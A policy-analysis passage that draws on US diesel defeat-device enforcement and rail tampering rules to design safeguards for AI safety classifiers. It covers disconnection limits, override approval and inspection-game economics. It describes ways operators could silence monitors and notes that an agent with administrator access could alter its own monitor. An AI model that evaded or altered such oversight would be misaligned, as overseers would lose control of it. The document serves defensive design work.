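| 10% | 12.2–21.4 | 81,000–186,500 |
| 20% | 23.8–42.0 | 156,000–347,000 |

These totals run from 2027 to 2050 or 2055. They rise almost in proportion to the share of trucks, so the forecast is only as accurate as the guess about how drivers would behave, and nobody has observed that behaviour. If California is right that 2 percent already tamper, the first row may be close to present conditions, and the proposal would cause only the increase above it.

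By the groups' figures, a $3.50 gallon of fluid treats about 50 gallons of diesel, so a truck that burns 15,000 gallons a year would save about $1,050 without the fluid. Most haulage firms probably wouldn't risk a penalty for that, even with weaker enforcement. They would be more tempted when a part failed and the repair would take the truck off the road for a week. A forecast of 20 percent seems high for the first few years, but a rise of two or three points is quite believable, which by California's estimate would be enough to do serious harm.

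The timing also counts against the proposal. The 2023 schedule was meant to address the same complaints, and it applies to engines that are only now reaching the market. The EPA would be dropping the schedule before anyone could see whether two weeks' notice and a final speed of 25 mph were enough. The agency has also started to address the underlying defect, and fewer false triggers would make the power cuts much easier to defend. In March 2026 it let manufacturers replace the troublesome fluid-quality sensors with sensors that measure nitrogen oxides, and its proposal would require better protection against freezing.

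The proposal was not yet final in late November 2026. On November 16, Clark (2026) wrote in *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* that the agency was still reviewing it, and on November 24 FleetOwner's *EPA 2027 updates* (2026) called the rules "down-to-the-wire". The EPA is also considering guidance that would let manufacturers remove the cuts from trucks already in use.

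### How long may a disconnected server run?

Much of the truckers' anger comes from the decision to treat a dead sensor much like an empty tank. A server should distinguish between such failures, but if the classifier itself has stopped, the model should stop too. In the earlier example, each day without the classifier would mean nine more dangerous answers. Restarting the classifier takes minutes, and a spare graphics card is cheap.

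If only the connection to the verifier has failed, the classifier is still blocking requests, so an immediate stop would protect nobody. The server can distinguish a lost connection from a stopped classifier if protected hardware releases the model's key only while the classifier is running. Without such hardware, a company could stop its classifier and claim that the connection had failed.

The verifier can set the limit by issuing a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. Suppose a server loses its connection *n* times a year for *m* hours on average, and long outages are rarer than short ones in the usual exponential pattern. With a grace period of *G* hours, the number of outages that cost an honest company anything is

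interruptions per year = *n* × e^(−*G*/*m*)

With 12 outages a year averaging 4 hours each, a 4-hour grace period would result in about 4.4 interruptions a year, a 12-hour period in 0.6, and a 24-hour period in 0.03, or one every 34 years. The true figure would be higher because real networks are also disrupted by occasional events such as floods. Even so, a 24-hour grace period would prevent nearly all interruptions for honest companies, and extending it to a week would mainly help dishonest ones.

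A company could get around a one-day limit by reconnecting for a minute every 23 hours. The limit should therefore apply to the total time disconnected, for instance 72 hours in any 30 days. Like the truck's timer, it should count only hours of use, so that a server left idle over Christmas doesn't use up its allowance.

A permanently disconnected server needs a permission that lasts longer, perhaps a month. When a staff member phones to read out the latest log hash, the verifier could read back a code that renews the permission.

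### Which functions should go first?

If the classifier is down, the system can't withdraw dangerous subjects first, because the server has no other way to distinguish a question about viruses from one about invoices. Any early restriction has to be one that a simple program can enforce without understanding the text. Restricting tools is a good place to start. An AI agent that can run commands or send email may do damage before anyone reads what it wrote, and one with administrator access could alter the monitor itself. The system can stop answering ordinary questions from staff last.

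For a lost connection, the schedule might look like this:

| Hours of use without contact | What the server does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Alerts staff and administrators |
| 24 | Stops agents from running commands and stops any retraining of the model |
| 48 | Limits each person to 20 requests a day |
| 72 | Stops the model |

The order matters more than the exact hours, which should be shorter for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Publishing the schedule in the licence would also help, since surprise is part of what truckers resent.

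European rules also limit a lorry with no fluid to 20 km/h, but manufacturers can delay the limit until the driver has switched off the engine, refuelled or parked for an hour, so that the lorry doesn't slow down on the motorway. A server could likewise let an agent finish a task that is already running. An agent that has moved half of a company's files, for example, may leave a worse mess by stopping than by finishing.

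### When stopping does harm

Shutting down a chatbot is usually just a nuisance, but a drone that shuts down in flight can fall on someone. An attacker can also trigger a shutdown deliberately to cause harm. Oesch and colleagues warned that a false tamper alarm could disable a heart monitor at a critical moment. They list containing and recovering from an attack as a security goal separate from keeping attackers out.

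For machines like these, the sensible response is to hand control to a simpler system. Many drones fly home or land when they lose their radio signal. Some insulin pumps that adjust the dose automatically go back to a preset rate when the glucose sensor fails. Neither device needs its more complex software to reach a tolerable state. An AI model that controls something physical should have a similar fallback, tested in advance, that needs neither the model nor the monitor. If no such fallback exists, as may be true of some new surgical robot, the designer has to choose between letting the machine run unmonitored and shutting it down, which is a good reason not to sell it yet.

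### Repair, research, emergencies and privacy

Operators sometimes have a good reason to switch off a working monitor. Repair is the easiest reason to accommodate. The Clean Air Act lets a mechanic disconnect an emission control to fix it, provided that it works properly afterwards. In February 2026, the EPA told makers of tractors and other off-road diesel machines that they could no longer use the Act as a reason to withhold repair tools or software. A technician who replaces the classifier on the company's server needs it off, but rarely needs the model to keep answering staff during the work, so a repair mode could restrict the model to a fixed set of test requests.

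People can define "repair" too broadly, however. In mid-2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on the "freedom to fix". Hughes (2026), in *Trump Claims 'Right To Repair' Victory*, regards it mainly as an attack on California's system for certifying replacement emission parts. Operators could be given the right to repair a monitor without being allowed to install one that does less.

Security researchers have to take monitors apart to find their flaws, as researchers did with Google's SafetyCore. A lock that keeps them out also keeps those flaws from being found, and it doesn't deter criminals. American copyright law generally forbids breaking digital locks, with an exemption for good-faith security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a broader exemption for research on bias and other harmful output from AI, largely because the researchers' main obstacle was the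 terms of their accounts with AI companies, which copyright law doesn't control. Developers can change those terms to allow the research. They can also give researchers a copy of the classifier on a separate machine, where switching it off exposes nothing dangerous.

An emergency is harder because it leaves no time for paperwork or for moving to another machine.

People who object to the monitor on privacy grounds usually object to its log. Encrypting or hashing the log entries, as described earlier, addresses most of this concern while the classifier keeps running. Pausing the log altogether would be a mistake, because anyone with something to hide could also cite privacy.

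### Whose computer is it?

Some people object to any program that a computer's owner can't switch off. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, argued in 2002 that hardware that enforces such a restriction makes a computer obey somebody other than its owner, and called it "treacherous computing". Whoever has that control can also use it for purposes unrelated to safety. In 2023 Polish security researchers reported that trains built by Newag contained code that stopped them from running after a stay at a competitor's workshop. Newag denies responsibility.

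A monitor's purpose can also expand. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud. Cryptographers warned that governments would demand additions to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

Another objection is that an outside lock is also a back door. If a developer can stop every licensed server, so can a thief who steals the developer's signing key or a government that orders the developer to act. A hospital in one country might reasonably hesitate to depend on a switch in another. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that even a customer as powerful as the Pentagon worries about a supplier's control over the AI it uses.

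The first reply is that the company on our server only licensed the model, and can run whatever else it likes on the same machine. This is a good answer for a business that took legal advice before signing a contract, but a poor one for someone who bought a phone in a shop.

A more general reply is that ownership doesn't include a right to endanger other people. Drivers own their cars, but the law forbids them to remove the catalytic converter because other people breathe the exhaust. This argument is convincing for a model that could help kill thousands of strangers, but much less so for a filter that blurs pictures on an adult's own phone. Even a serious harm doesn't settle the matter alone. Apple's critics accepted that the harm its tool targeted was terrible, but still thought the tool too easy to turn to other uses.

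Designers can partly answer the back-door objection by limiting what an outside party can do. A permission that lapses after a month doesn't let a thief halt a thousand hospitals in an afternoon, as a remote stop command would. Hardware that can only withhold the model's key can't read the hospital's files. Publishing the code lets outsiders confirm both limits. But the developer can still stop the system eventually by refusing to renew the permission, so a customer with a lot at stake should insist that an independent body can renew it if the developer refuses without a reason.

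### What European drivers may switch off

Lawmakers in the European Union faced a mild version of this argument when they made several safety systems compulsory in new cars. Their General Safety Regulation of 2019 gives different answers for different systems:

| System | May the driver switch it off? |
|---|---|
| Speed-limit assistance | Yes, until the next start |
| Emergency braking and lane keeping | Yes, but only one at a time, through a sequence of actions, and until the next start |
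| Warning sounds for braking and lane keeping | Yes, easily, while the system itself keeps working |
| Event data recorder, which stores the seconds around a crash | No |

Drivers can override speed assistance and lane keeping at any moment, which is sensible because these systems misread road signs and worn markings. But the systems turn back on for every trip, so a driver who is tired of them has to switch them off each time. By contrast, a manager who is irritated by a classifier can disable it permanently by raising its threshold once.

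The recorder is the only system that the driver cannot switch off. The regulation makes this easier to accept by limiting what the recorder may store. The data must be anonymous and protected from manipulation, and may not include the last four digits of the vehicle identification number, which help identify the individual car.

An AI monitor could follow the same pattern. Staff could mute its alerts freely, and an authorised person could loosen the blocking for a limited time, after which it would return to normal automatically. The log would stay on throughout and record as little as possible.

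### An override that a second party approves

US rules for diesel engines already offer a working model for emergencies. EPA's *Standards of Performance for Stationary Compression Ignition Internal Combustion Engines* (2016) allowed manufacturers to build a dormant override into stationary diesel engines, such as hospital generators, for use when a power cut would put lives at risk. One of EPA's examples is an engine that powers a data centre routing emergency calls.

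The operator can use the override once without permission, because waiting for it could kill someone. The override lasts at most 120 engine hours, and using it again requires a temporary code or similar permission from the manufacturer. The engine counts every activation in memory that survives a loss of power. Within 60 days, the operator must send the manufacturer a report naming an official, such as a sheriff or fire marshal, who can confirm the emergency. The EPA can later decide that the operator had no good reason and impose a penalty, though it may reduce the penalty for someone who acted in good faith. During the emergency, the engine must still meet an older, looser pollution standard.

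Suppose ransomware strikes on a Saturday night and the classifier on the company's server keeps blocking an analyst's questions about the malicious code. The analyst asks for an override limited to malware, two named accounts and four hours. Protected hardware checks the approvers' signatures, then loosens the classifier for malware. The classifier still blocks everything else it normally would. The licence should rule out any override for biological weapons, since no emergency at an ordinary company requires help making them. The log records each request made under the override, everyone with access sees an alert, and the old settings return after four hours.

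The choice of approver matters. If only the developer can approve, an analyst may find nobody awake, and a thief who steals the developer's key can approve anything. It would be better to accept any two of three independent approvers, for example the developer, an auditor and a national cybersecurity agency. If each one fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two fail is

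P = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If two of three approvers must agree and each is unreachable 10 percent of the time, a genuine request fails 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a single approver. If each has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt or hacked, the chance of a false approval falls from 1 percent to 0.03 percent. The 0.03 percent figure is optimistic because one hacker may well get into two organisations, but the arrangement is still better than a single approver on both measures.

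In the rare case that lives are at risk and no approver can be reached, the company could activate the override once on its own, as the operator of a generator can. The hardware would then block a second use until the approvers had reset it. The company should report why it used the override within a week, because sixty days is too long to wait when the model's answers might contain working malware. An auditor should also read a sample of those answers. The count of activations stays in the hardware, so a company that uses the override too often can't erase the record.

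## What did enforcement against vehicle tampering achieve?

Rules about overrides and repairs matter little if an operator can ignore them without consequence. For American vehicles, the Clean Air Act enforces such rules through two bans, which EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) quotes in full. The first forbids removing an emission control or making it inoperative, though once the buyer has the vehicle it applies only to people who do this knowingly. The second forbids making, selling or installing a part if one of its principal effects is to defeat an emission control and the person knows, or should know, that buyers will use it that way. Software counts as a part, and on-board diagnostics count as an emission control.

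Neither ban prohibits driving an altered vehicle, so someone who buys a truck that a previous owner altered can drive it without breaking either one. Many states have their own laws against this, however.

Shops usually alter a diesel truck in two steps. They "delete" its emissions controls by removing the particulate filter, the catalyst or both, often replacing them with a plain pipe. The onboard diagnostics would then light the warning lamp and store a fault code, so the shop also "tunes" the truck by loading software that keeps the diagnostics from reporting anything. The criminal cases depended on the tuning, although deleting causes most of the pollution.

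### Why EPA pursued sellers

EPA concentrated on companies that made and sold defeat devices, shops that routinely deleted emissions controls, and firms that altered whole fleets. One manufacturer's sales records can cover tens of thousands of trucks, while an investigation of a private owner usually uncovers one truck. In 2020 the maximum penalty for each act of tampering was $48,192 for a manufacturer or dealer and $4,819 for an individual. The maximum for each defeat device was also $4,819, so a company that had sold 10,000 of them faced a potential penalty of about $48 million.

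EPA can't delegate enforcement of these bans to the states, though it does so for many factory rules. Instead, it encouraged the states to use their own laws against owners, hoping to reduce demand while it dealt with supply.

The sales records also provided the best available estimate of the amount of tampering. EPA's engineers took figures from 26 companies and assumed that each copy of the delete software went into one truck. This is fairly safe because the sellers typically locked each copy to one vehicle's identification number, presumably so that customers couldn't share it. The engineers concluded that more than 550,000 diesel pickups lost their emission controls between 2010 and 2019, about 15 percent of those built with them. Over their lifetimes, these trucks will emit over 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides, about a ton each, which is similar to the effect of adding 9 million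 legal trucks to the roads.

EPA warns that this isn't a national estimate of tampering. It covers only pickups of 8,500 to 14,000 pounds that lost their controls completely and belonged to customers of companies EPA had investigated. The true number of altered pickups is therefore probably higher, unless many buyers never installed the software or later restored their trucks. But the 15 percent can't be applied to other vehicles, because tampering seems to be especially common among these pickups. California's regulators, for example, assume a rate of 2 percent for heavy trucks.

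### The campaign of 2020 to 2023

EPA made defeat devices a national enforcement priority for the fiscal years 2020 to 2023. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* gives the results:

| | Civil | Criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Completed cases | 172 | 17 |
| Penalties | $55.5 million | $5.6 million |
| Time in prison | None possible | 54 months in total |

Civil penalties averaged about $323,000 per case, and prison time averaged just over three months per criminal case. EPA also trained inspectors from 26 states and the District of Columbia.

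In January 2023, before the campaign had ended, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Is Not on Track to Reach Its National Compliance Initiative* (2023) found that the agency's enforcement office would miss 10 of the 40 targets in its own plan. The auditors couldn't judge another six because the plan didn't define them clearly enough, and they found that headquarters and the regional offices had interpreted its requirements inconsistently. In *Response to the Office of Inspector General Report*, Starfield (2023) replied for the enforcement office that it would carry out its proposed corrective actions but was disappointed that the auditors hadn't recognised its accomplishments.

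Finishing 172 cases in four years is a lot of work, even if EPA missed a quarter of its targets. But the audit checked progress against a plan, and EPA's results are mostly counts of cases and money, so neither shows whether the campaign reduced tampering. To find out, someone would have to repeat the earlier estimate of altered trucks for the 2020s and compare the two. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to think that the campaign took some large suppliers out of the market, but not to claim that it made tampering rare.

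When the campaign ended, EPA under President Biden left defeat devices off its list of top enforcement priorities for 2024 to 2027 and returned them to ordinary status. SEMA News' *Aftermarket Defeat Devices Removed From EPA's Top Enforcement Priorities List* took this as recognition of the parts industry's progress, as one would expect from the industry's trade association. This loss of priority came before the much larger changes of 2026.

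### What sellers earned and what they paid

*Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) describes a business that charged up to $4,500 a truck to disable diagnostic software remotely and took in $4.3 million over two years. The owner was sentenced to four months in prison and fined $25,000. Guillén reports that Jonathan Achtemeier received the same sentence in February 2025, so he was evidently the owner.

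| Defendant | Money taken in | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Achtemeier | $4.3 million in two years | 4 months in prison, $25,000 fine |
| Barry Pierce, Idaho | $14 million at one of his companies in 2018 and part of 2019 | 4 months in prison, $1 million fine shared with his businesses |
| Rudy's Performance Parts and its owner, Aaron Rudolf | About $33 million from imitation tuners alone | Probation, $3 million in criminal fines, $7 million civil penalty |

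The sellers' profits were smaller than their revenue, and the penalties don't include legal fees or lost business. Four months in prison is also serious for someone who runs a garage. Even so, a seller who looked only at the fines could have treated them as a business expense.

The Rudy's case also shows how supply recovers after a manufacturer leaves the market. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Auto Parts Seller and Its Owner to Pay $10M*, the company's best-selling product was another firm's delete tuner, a device that reprograms a truck's computer. When that firm stopped making it, Rudy's hired a technician to convert other tuners into imitations. It later paid $850,000 for a laptop with the conversion software and made the imitations itself. In all, it sold about 43,900 of them.

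The government's civil suit covered more than 250,000 products, including hardware. The $7 million civil penalty works out at

$7,000,000 / 250,000 = $28 per product

At the 2020 maximum of $4,819 each, the penalty would have been about $1.2 billion. The Justice Department settled for far less because it based the penalty on what Rudy's and Rudolf could afford. The settlement also bars them from selling defeat devices, passing on the designs or profiting from anyone else's. For a firm that depended on these products, the ban may well cost more than the penalty.

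Pursuing sellers is harder when it is unclear who the seller is. In 2023 the US government sued eBay over defeat devices that other people had listed on its site. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024, partly because US law protects websites from liability for what their users post.

### Was silencing the diagnostics a crime?

The two bans carry civil penalties but no prison time, so prosecutors brought criminal cases under another section of the Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly tamper with "any monitoring device or method required to be maintained or followed". That section is in the part of the Act that covers power stations and factories, whose owners must maintain instruments that measure their pollution. Applying it to vehicle tampering was new, and the law firm Sidley (2018) called it an aggressive interpretation. Sidley later represented Rudy's, so it isn't a neutral source.

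Criminal prosecution for tampering rests on two claims, that a vehicle's diagnostics are a monitoring device and that the law requires someone to maintain them. Tracy Coiteux, who owned a truck shop in Washington state with her husband, contested both. In May 2024 a jury convicted her of conspiracy and 11 counts of tampering, on evidence that included her text messages and customers' invoices. In *United States of America v. Tracy Coiteux* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to overturn the verdict. It held that diagnostics are a monitoring device in the ordinary sense of the words, and that Congress and other courts had described them that way. It also held that prosecutors had to prove that Coiteux knew what she was doing, but not that she knew it was illegal. She received four years' probation and a $10,000 fine, according to the National Agricultural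 Law Center.

Coiteux appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Vehicle Emissions Tampering* (2025) sets out her arguments and adds some of its own. Manufacturers must install diagnostics and some states must inspect them, but Coiteux argued that nobody has a duty to maintain them. A driver can ignore the "check engine" light for years, while a factory owner has to calibrate the instruments on a chimney. Coiteux also argued that diagnostics report faults rather than measure exhaust, and that shops had no fair warning because the government had treated tampering as a civil matter for nearly three decades.

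Arnold & Porter, a law firm, points out that it would be odd for removing the filter to be only a civil offence while hiding its removal from the computer is a felony. But the law often punishes concealment more severely than the thing concealed. The claim that diagnostics aren't a monitoring device also seems weak, since their purpose is to monitor the emission controls. The maintenance argument is much stronger. The phrase "required to be maintained" must have some meaning, and Coiteux's lawyers said that no district court had fully considered it. The judge's 2024 order mostly refers to devices "required under" the Act, which isn't quite the same.

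CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* describes an internal memo in which EPA's career attorneys responded that the law requires diagnostics to be maintained in "multiple respects". They wrote that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use, not just when new. At least two other district courts, in Missouri and Virginia, had followed the ruling against Coiteux. Prosecutors were winning in the lower courts, but no appeals court had yet upheld their theory.

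### The reversal of 2026

The Ninth Circuit never ruled on it. On January 21, 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered federal prosecutors to drop their pending criminal cases over defeat devices and bring no new ones. He relied on the defence argument about maintenance. CBS News reported that the order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and over 20 investigations, and that EPA's new head of enforcement told staff to stop criminal work on tampering with emissions software.

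The Justice Department said in a post on X that it was "exercising its enforcement discretion", wanted to avoid "overcriminalization", and would still bring civil cases "when appropriate" (quoted in Guillén 2026, *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'*). It didn't publish the memo, and National Law Review noted confusion about whether the memo applied to manufacturers, as in the Volkswagen case. The wording suggests it was meant for parts and software added after a sale. It may not cover fraud at inspection stations, as alleged in the OBDNator case, since the Department still listed a criminal emissions-testing case in June.

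On the day of the announcement, the government also asked to dismiss the case against Coiteux. NACDL's *United States v. Coiteux et al*, a record kept by an association of defence lawyers, shows that the Ninth Circuit sent the case back in February. The district court dismissed it in March "with prejudice", so prosecutors can't bring the same charges again. Andy Mergen, a former appellate lawyer at the Justice Department, told CBS News that Blanche's memo was "essentially a confession of error" and questioned whether the Department had followed its usual rigorous process.

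Also in March, a court ended Rudy's probation early and cancelled the criminal fines the company hadn't yet paid. Sidley, which obtained this for Rudy's, says nobody opposed the request. Rudy's and Rudolf have therefore presumably paid less than the $10 million they agreed to pay.

*Trump directs rollback of emissions penalties for those who fix cars* (Marquette, 2026) reports that in a June memorandum, President Trump told EPA not to prioritise civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to the original configuration. He also told the agency to explain which repairs are legal and to speed up the testing of replacement parts, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). Read literally, the memorandum doesn't help anyone who deletes a filter, because a truck without one is no longer in its original configuration.

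On July 3, Trump pardoned nine people, including Achtemeier, Pierce and Rudolf, and described their crimes as "fixing their car". Another of the nine, Matt Geouge of North Carolina, had sold more than 14,000 defeat devices and had carried on after EPA warned him in 2015, Guillén reports. The smaller cases included Tim Clancy of Oregon, who had altered at least 13 trucks that belonged to his own logistics company, and Mackenzie Spurlock of Alaska, who had altered at least 20 diesel vehicles. Trump's description doesn't fit any of these cases well, and it is plainly wrong for the people who sold thousands of devices.

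### How much did the criminal cases matter?

Supporters of the change had better arguments than the President's description. Many of the convicted mechanics said they were helping customers who couldn't afford to repair their emission systems. The complaints about faulty sensors and sudden power cuts make it believable that some of those customers were desperate. Analysts cited in *Justice Department Pulls Back on Criminal Prosecution of Diesel Emissions Deletes* (Roberts and Lockridge, 2026) thought fear of prosecution had made some garages reluctant to work even on used trucks that arrived already altered. Republican lawmakers complained that prosecutors were targeting small businesses instead of large polluters.

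Hardship doesn't explain sales of thousands of devices, though. Some sellers said they hadn't known the work was illegal, but EPA had warned at least some of them. Critics of the change also stress the harm to other people. Laura Kate Bender of the American Lung Association told Reichley that medium and heavy trucks make up 6 percent of vehicles but produce 59 percent of the nitrogen oxides from road traffic. That figure covers all such trucks, most of them legal, so it shows why working emissions controls matter but not how much pollution comes from tampering.

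Civil enforcement remains lawful. Penalties can still reach tens of thousands of dollars per vehicle, and the January decision doesn't stop states from enforcing their own laws. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina (2023) refused to dismiss the civil suit against Rudy's. The dispute over "required to be maintained" doesn't affect the two bans that such suits are based on.

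It is harder to tell how actively EPA is using its civil powers. DieselNet's *US DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges* (2026) notes that the agency's page on the campaign gives no details for 2024 or 2025. If EPA now brings few civil cases, the end of criminal cases matters a great deal. There were only seventeen criminal cases in four years, but sellers can't easily offset the risk of prison by raising the price of a tuner, as they can with a fine.

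### The rule for locomotives

American railways have a simpler rule against silencing monitors. It followed a crash in January 1987, when three Conrail locomotives ran past their signals near Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, killing sixteen people. Investigators found that somebody had muffled a warning whistle in the lead locomotive's cab with tape and that a signal display was missing a bulb. The following year, Congress told the railway regulator to forbid tampering with safety and monitoring devices, and made individuals liable for it.

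The resulting rule defines a safety device by its purpose. It covers locomotive equipment that checks whether the driver is alert and obeying signals, or that records how the train is running. It therefore explicitly protects both the alarm and its log, whether or not a recorder counts as a "monitor".

| | Clean Air Act bans on vehicle tampering | Rail tampering rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the device | Forbidden to anyone who does it knowingly | Forbidden to any individual who does it wilfully |
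| Running the machine with the device disabled | Not mentioned | Forbidden to anyone who does it knowingly |
| The company that runs the machine | Liable if it tampers or causes tampering | Liable if it runs the train, even if someone else tampered |
| Selling the means to tamper | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Loss of the right to do the job | No | Possible for individuals |

The second row matters most in practice. A train driver who finds tape over the whistle can't excuse running the train by saying the previous crew put it there. The rule also lists when a device may be off, such as when the locomotive isn't controlling the train, so crews don't have to guess.

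None of this proves that tampering became rarer after the rule took effect. Railways are also easier to police than pickup owners, because there are few railways and every train driver needs a certificate that the employer can revoke. But the company with its own server is more like a railway in this respect, because the developer knows its identity and its administrators are named people whose access the company can withdraw.

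### Lessons for a law on AI monitors

The Justice Department justified dropping its criminal cases by disputing the reach of a phrase written for factory chimneys. A legislature that wants to protect AI monitors could avoid a similar dispute by defining them by purpose, as the rail rule does, and by stating who has to keep them working. If a law only forbade tampering with "required" monitors, the company could argue that only its licence, not the law, required the classifier. A law that also forbade knowingly running the model while its monitor was off would cover a manager who finds that the classifier has stopped and doesn't restore it. Regulators could use a heartbeat alert or an email to prove that the manager knew, and wouldn't need to prove who had stopped the classifier.

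Pursuing sellers should work where many customers buy the same tool, such as a device that fools a car's attention monitor. It worked reasonably well for trucks partly because the sellers charged hundreds or thousands of dollars, kept sales records and locked each copy of the tool to one vehicle. Software that disables a classifier may be free and have no identifiable author, and anyone can copy it. The administrators of a company's server can stop the classifier with the access they already have, so there is no seller to pursue and the law has to apply to the operator.

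A ban on tools for silencing monitors would also have to protect people who take monitors apart to find flaws. The Clean Air Act judges a part by what it mainly does and what its maker knows about the buyers, and these tests are a reasonable start. They would be harder to apply to code, because the same program can demonstrate a flaw to a developer and exploit it on a customer's server.

The government has now changed federal policy twice by choosing which cases to bring. Trump's first administration stepped up enforcement against tampering, and the second abandoned criminal cases without changing the law. Will Humble, a former director of Arizona's health department, told Reichley that this let the government weaken the law without a formal rulemaking, which could have taken up to two years. Humble added that the next president could reverse the policy just as easily. The pardons and dismissed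 charges could not be reversed as easily, and future defendants will cite the Justice Department's own argument against it.

Some protections don't depend on prosecutors. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters, and in 2020 a group of Utah doctors won civil penalties this way against the stars of *Diesel Brothers*, a television programme about modified trucks. California still checks for permanent codes and altered software when it inspects vehicles, whatever the Justice Department decides. For an AI monitor, the nearest equivalents would be a right to sue for people harmed by a silenced monitor, and a decryption key that the developer withholds from any server that can't show its classifier is running. A government could change either of these, but it would have to do so openly, by changing the law or pressuring a developer, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

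## How often must deployments be inspected for tampering not to pay?

The sellers of diesel defeat devices often paid penalties that were small compared with their revenue. But deterrence depends on the likelihood of being penalised as well as the size of the penalty, so a modest penalty can be enough if people are nearly certain to pay it. Economists have analysed lawbreaking in these terms since Gary Becker's work in 1968.

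Suppose the company with its own server gains *g* if it silences its classifier undetected, and loses *F* if the verifier catches it. If the chance of getting caught is *q*, tampering pays on average when

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qF* > 0, or *q* < *g* / (*g* + *F*)

If an operator gains $10,000 by tampering undetected and loses $100,000 if caught, tampering pays only when the chance of getting caught is below 10,000 / 110,000, or about 9.1 percent.

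The verifier has to inspect more often than that, because inspections sometimes fail. Heyes (1994), in *Endogenous Inspectability*, notes that an inspector may miss a violation, or find it without enough evidence to impose a penalty. If inspections catch half of all tampering, the verifier must inspect 18.2 percent of deployments, or 1,818 out of 10,000, in the time it takes a company to gain the $10,000. If inspections caught 90 percent, 1,010 would be enough. Attestation and logs with detectable gaps could therefore replace many visits by helping inspectors catch more tampering.

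*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about audits of how companies handle personal data. An auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls, and spots 80 percent of the faults in those, has a 32 percent chance of catching any given fault. Over three yearly audits the chance rises to

1 − (1 − 0.32)³ ≈ 0.686

The paper recommends automated checks and better targeting instead of more auditors. The three-year figure assumes that the fault is still there at each inspection, which is true of a gap in a log but not of a classifier that the company restarts before every visit.

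The $10,000 may also be far too low. In the earlier example, wrongful blocks cost the company nearly 17 hours of work a day. At $50 an hour and 250 working days a year, silencing the classifier would save about $208,000 a year, and deterring the company would require a 68 percent chance of catching it each year. If inspections catch only half of tampering, even inspecting every deployment once a year would not be enough. A classifier with a tenth as many wrongful blocks would reduce the gain to about $21,000 and the required chance to 17 percent. Reducing wrongful blocks may therefore improve compliance more than any affordable number of inspectors would.

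### The inspection game

So far the chance of an inspection has been a fixed number, but inspectors also respond to incentives. Game theorists model this interaction as an "inspection game". According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), early work on these games dealt with arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later work covered taxes, accounting and pollution.

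*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the standard version of the inspection game. The inspector loses *k* for each inspection and gains *r* for catching a violator. The table lists the company's payoff first and the verifier's second.

| | Verifier inspects | Verifier stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Company tampers | −*F*, *r* − *k* | *g*, 0 |
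| Company complies | 0, −*k* | 0, 0 |

No combination in the table is stable. If companies tamper, the verifier wants to inspect. Once it inspects, companies prefer to comply, which makes inspections a waste of money, and once the inspections stop, tampering pays again. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides act at random, each just often enough to leave the other indifferent. If an inspection catches tampering with probability *d*, the rates are

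share of companies tampering = *k* / (*dr*)

share of deployments inspected = *g* / (*d*(*g* + *F*))

Suppose an inspection costs $2,000, catching a violator is worth $40,000 to the verifier, and inspections catch half of tampering. The verifier then inspects 18.2 percent of deployments, as before, but 10 percent of companies tamper. If fewer tampered, the average inspection would cost more than it was worth, and the verifier would inspect less often.

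The tampering rate doesn't depend on the penalty, *F*. If *F* doubles to $200,000, the inspection rate falls to 9.5 percent but the tampering rate stays at 10 percent, because the verifier relies on the bigger penalty and inspects less.

People don't behave quite as this theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play a version of the game in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. A theft gained the thief 5 points, and the punishment was either 6 or 25 points. In theory, the harsher punishment should have cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent and left theft at 50 percent. In the experiment, inspections and theft both fell. Inspectors cut back less than the theory predicts, so the harsher punishment still deterred thieves.

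A regulator with analysts and a budget may come closer to the theory than volunteers in a laboratory. The same problem appears when both players are AI models. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write code and another to audit it, and point out that harsher penalties for the coder weaken the auditor's incentive to audit. Their auditor also loses points for false alarms, which weakens that incentive further. To counter this, they adjusted the rewards throughout training, which reduced made-up answers on programming tests by as much as 52 percent, but a legislature can't change its fines that often.

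It can, however, take the decision away from the inspector. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) shows that an inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it. If the verifier must inspect 19 percent of deployments whatever it finds, tampering loses money on average and the 10 percent have no reason to continue. In the model in *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016), the inspected party obeys the law as long as inspections remain. A company that knows the year's inspections are over can tamper until January without being caught, so the verifier should draw names at random every month and leave recently inspected companies in the draw.

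The commitment will be hard to keep. After inspectors have found almost nothing for five years, somebody will propose cutting their budget, and if the cut goes through, tampering will be worthwhile again.

### Inspecting past offenders more often

In 2005, the US Environmental Protection Agency inspected or evaluated about 21,000 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities it regulated, or fewer than 2 percent (Stafford 2008, *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*). Fines were also thought to be small, yet most facilities seemed to comply.

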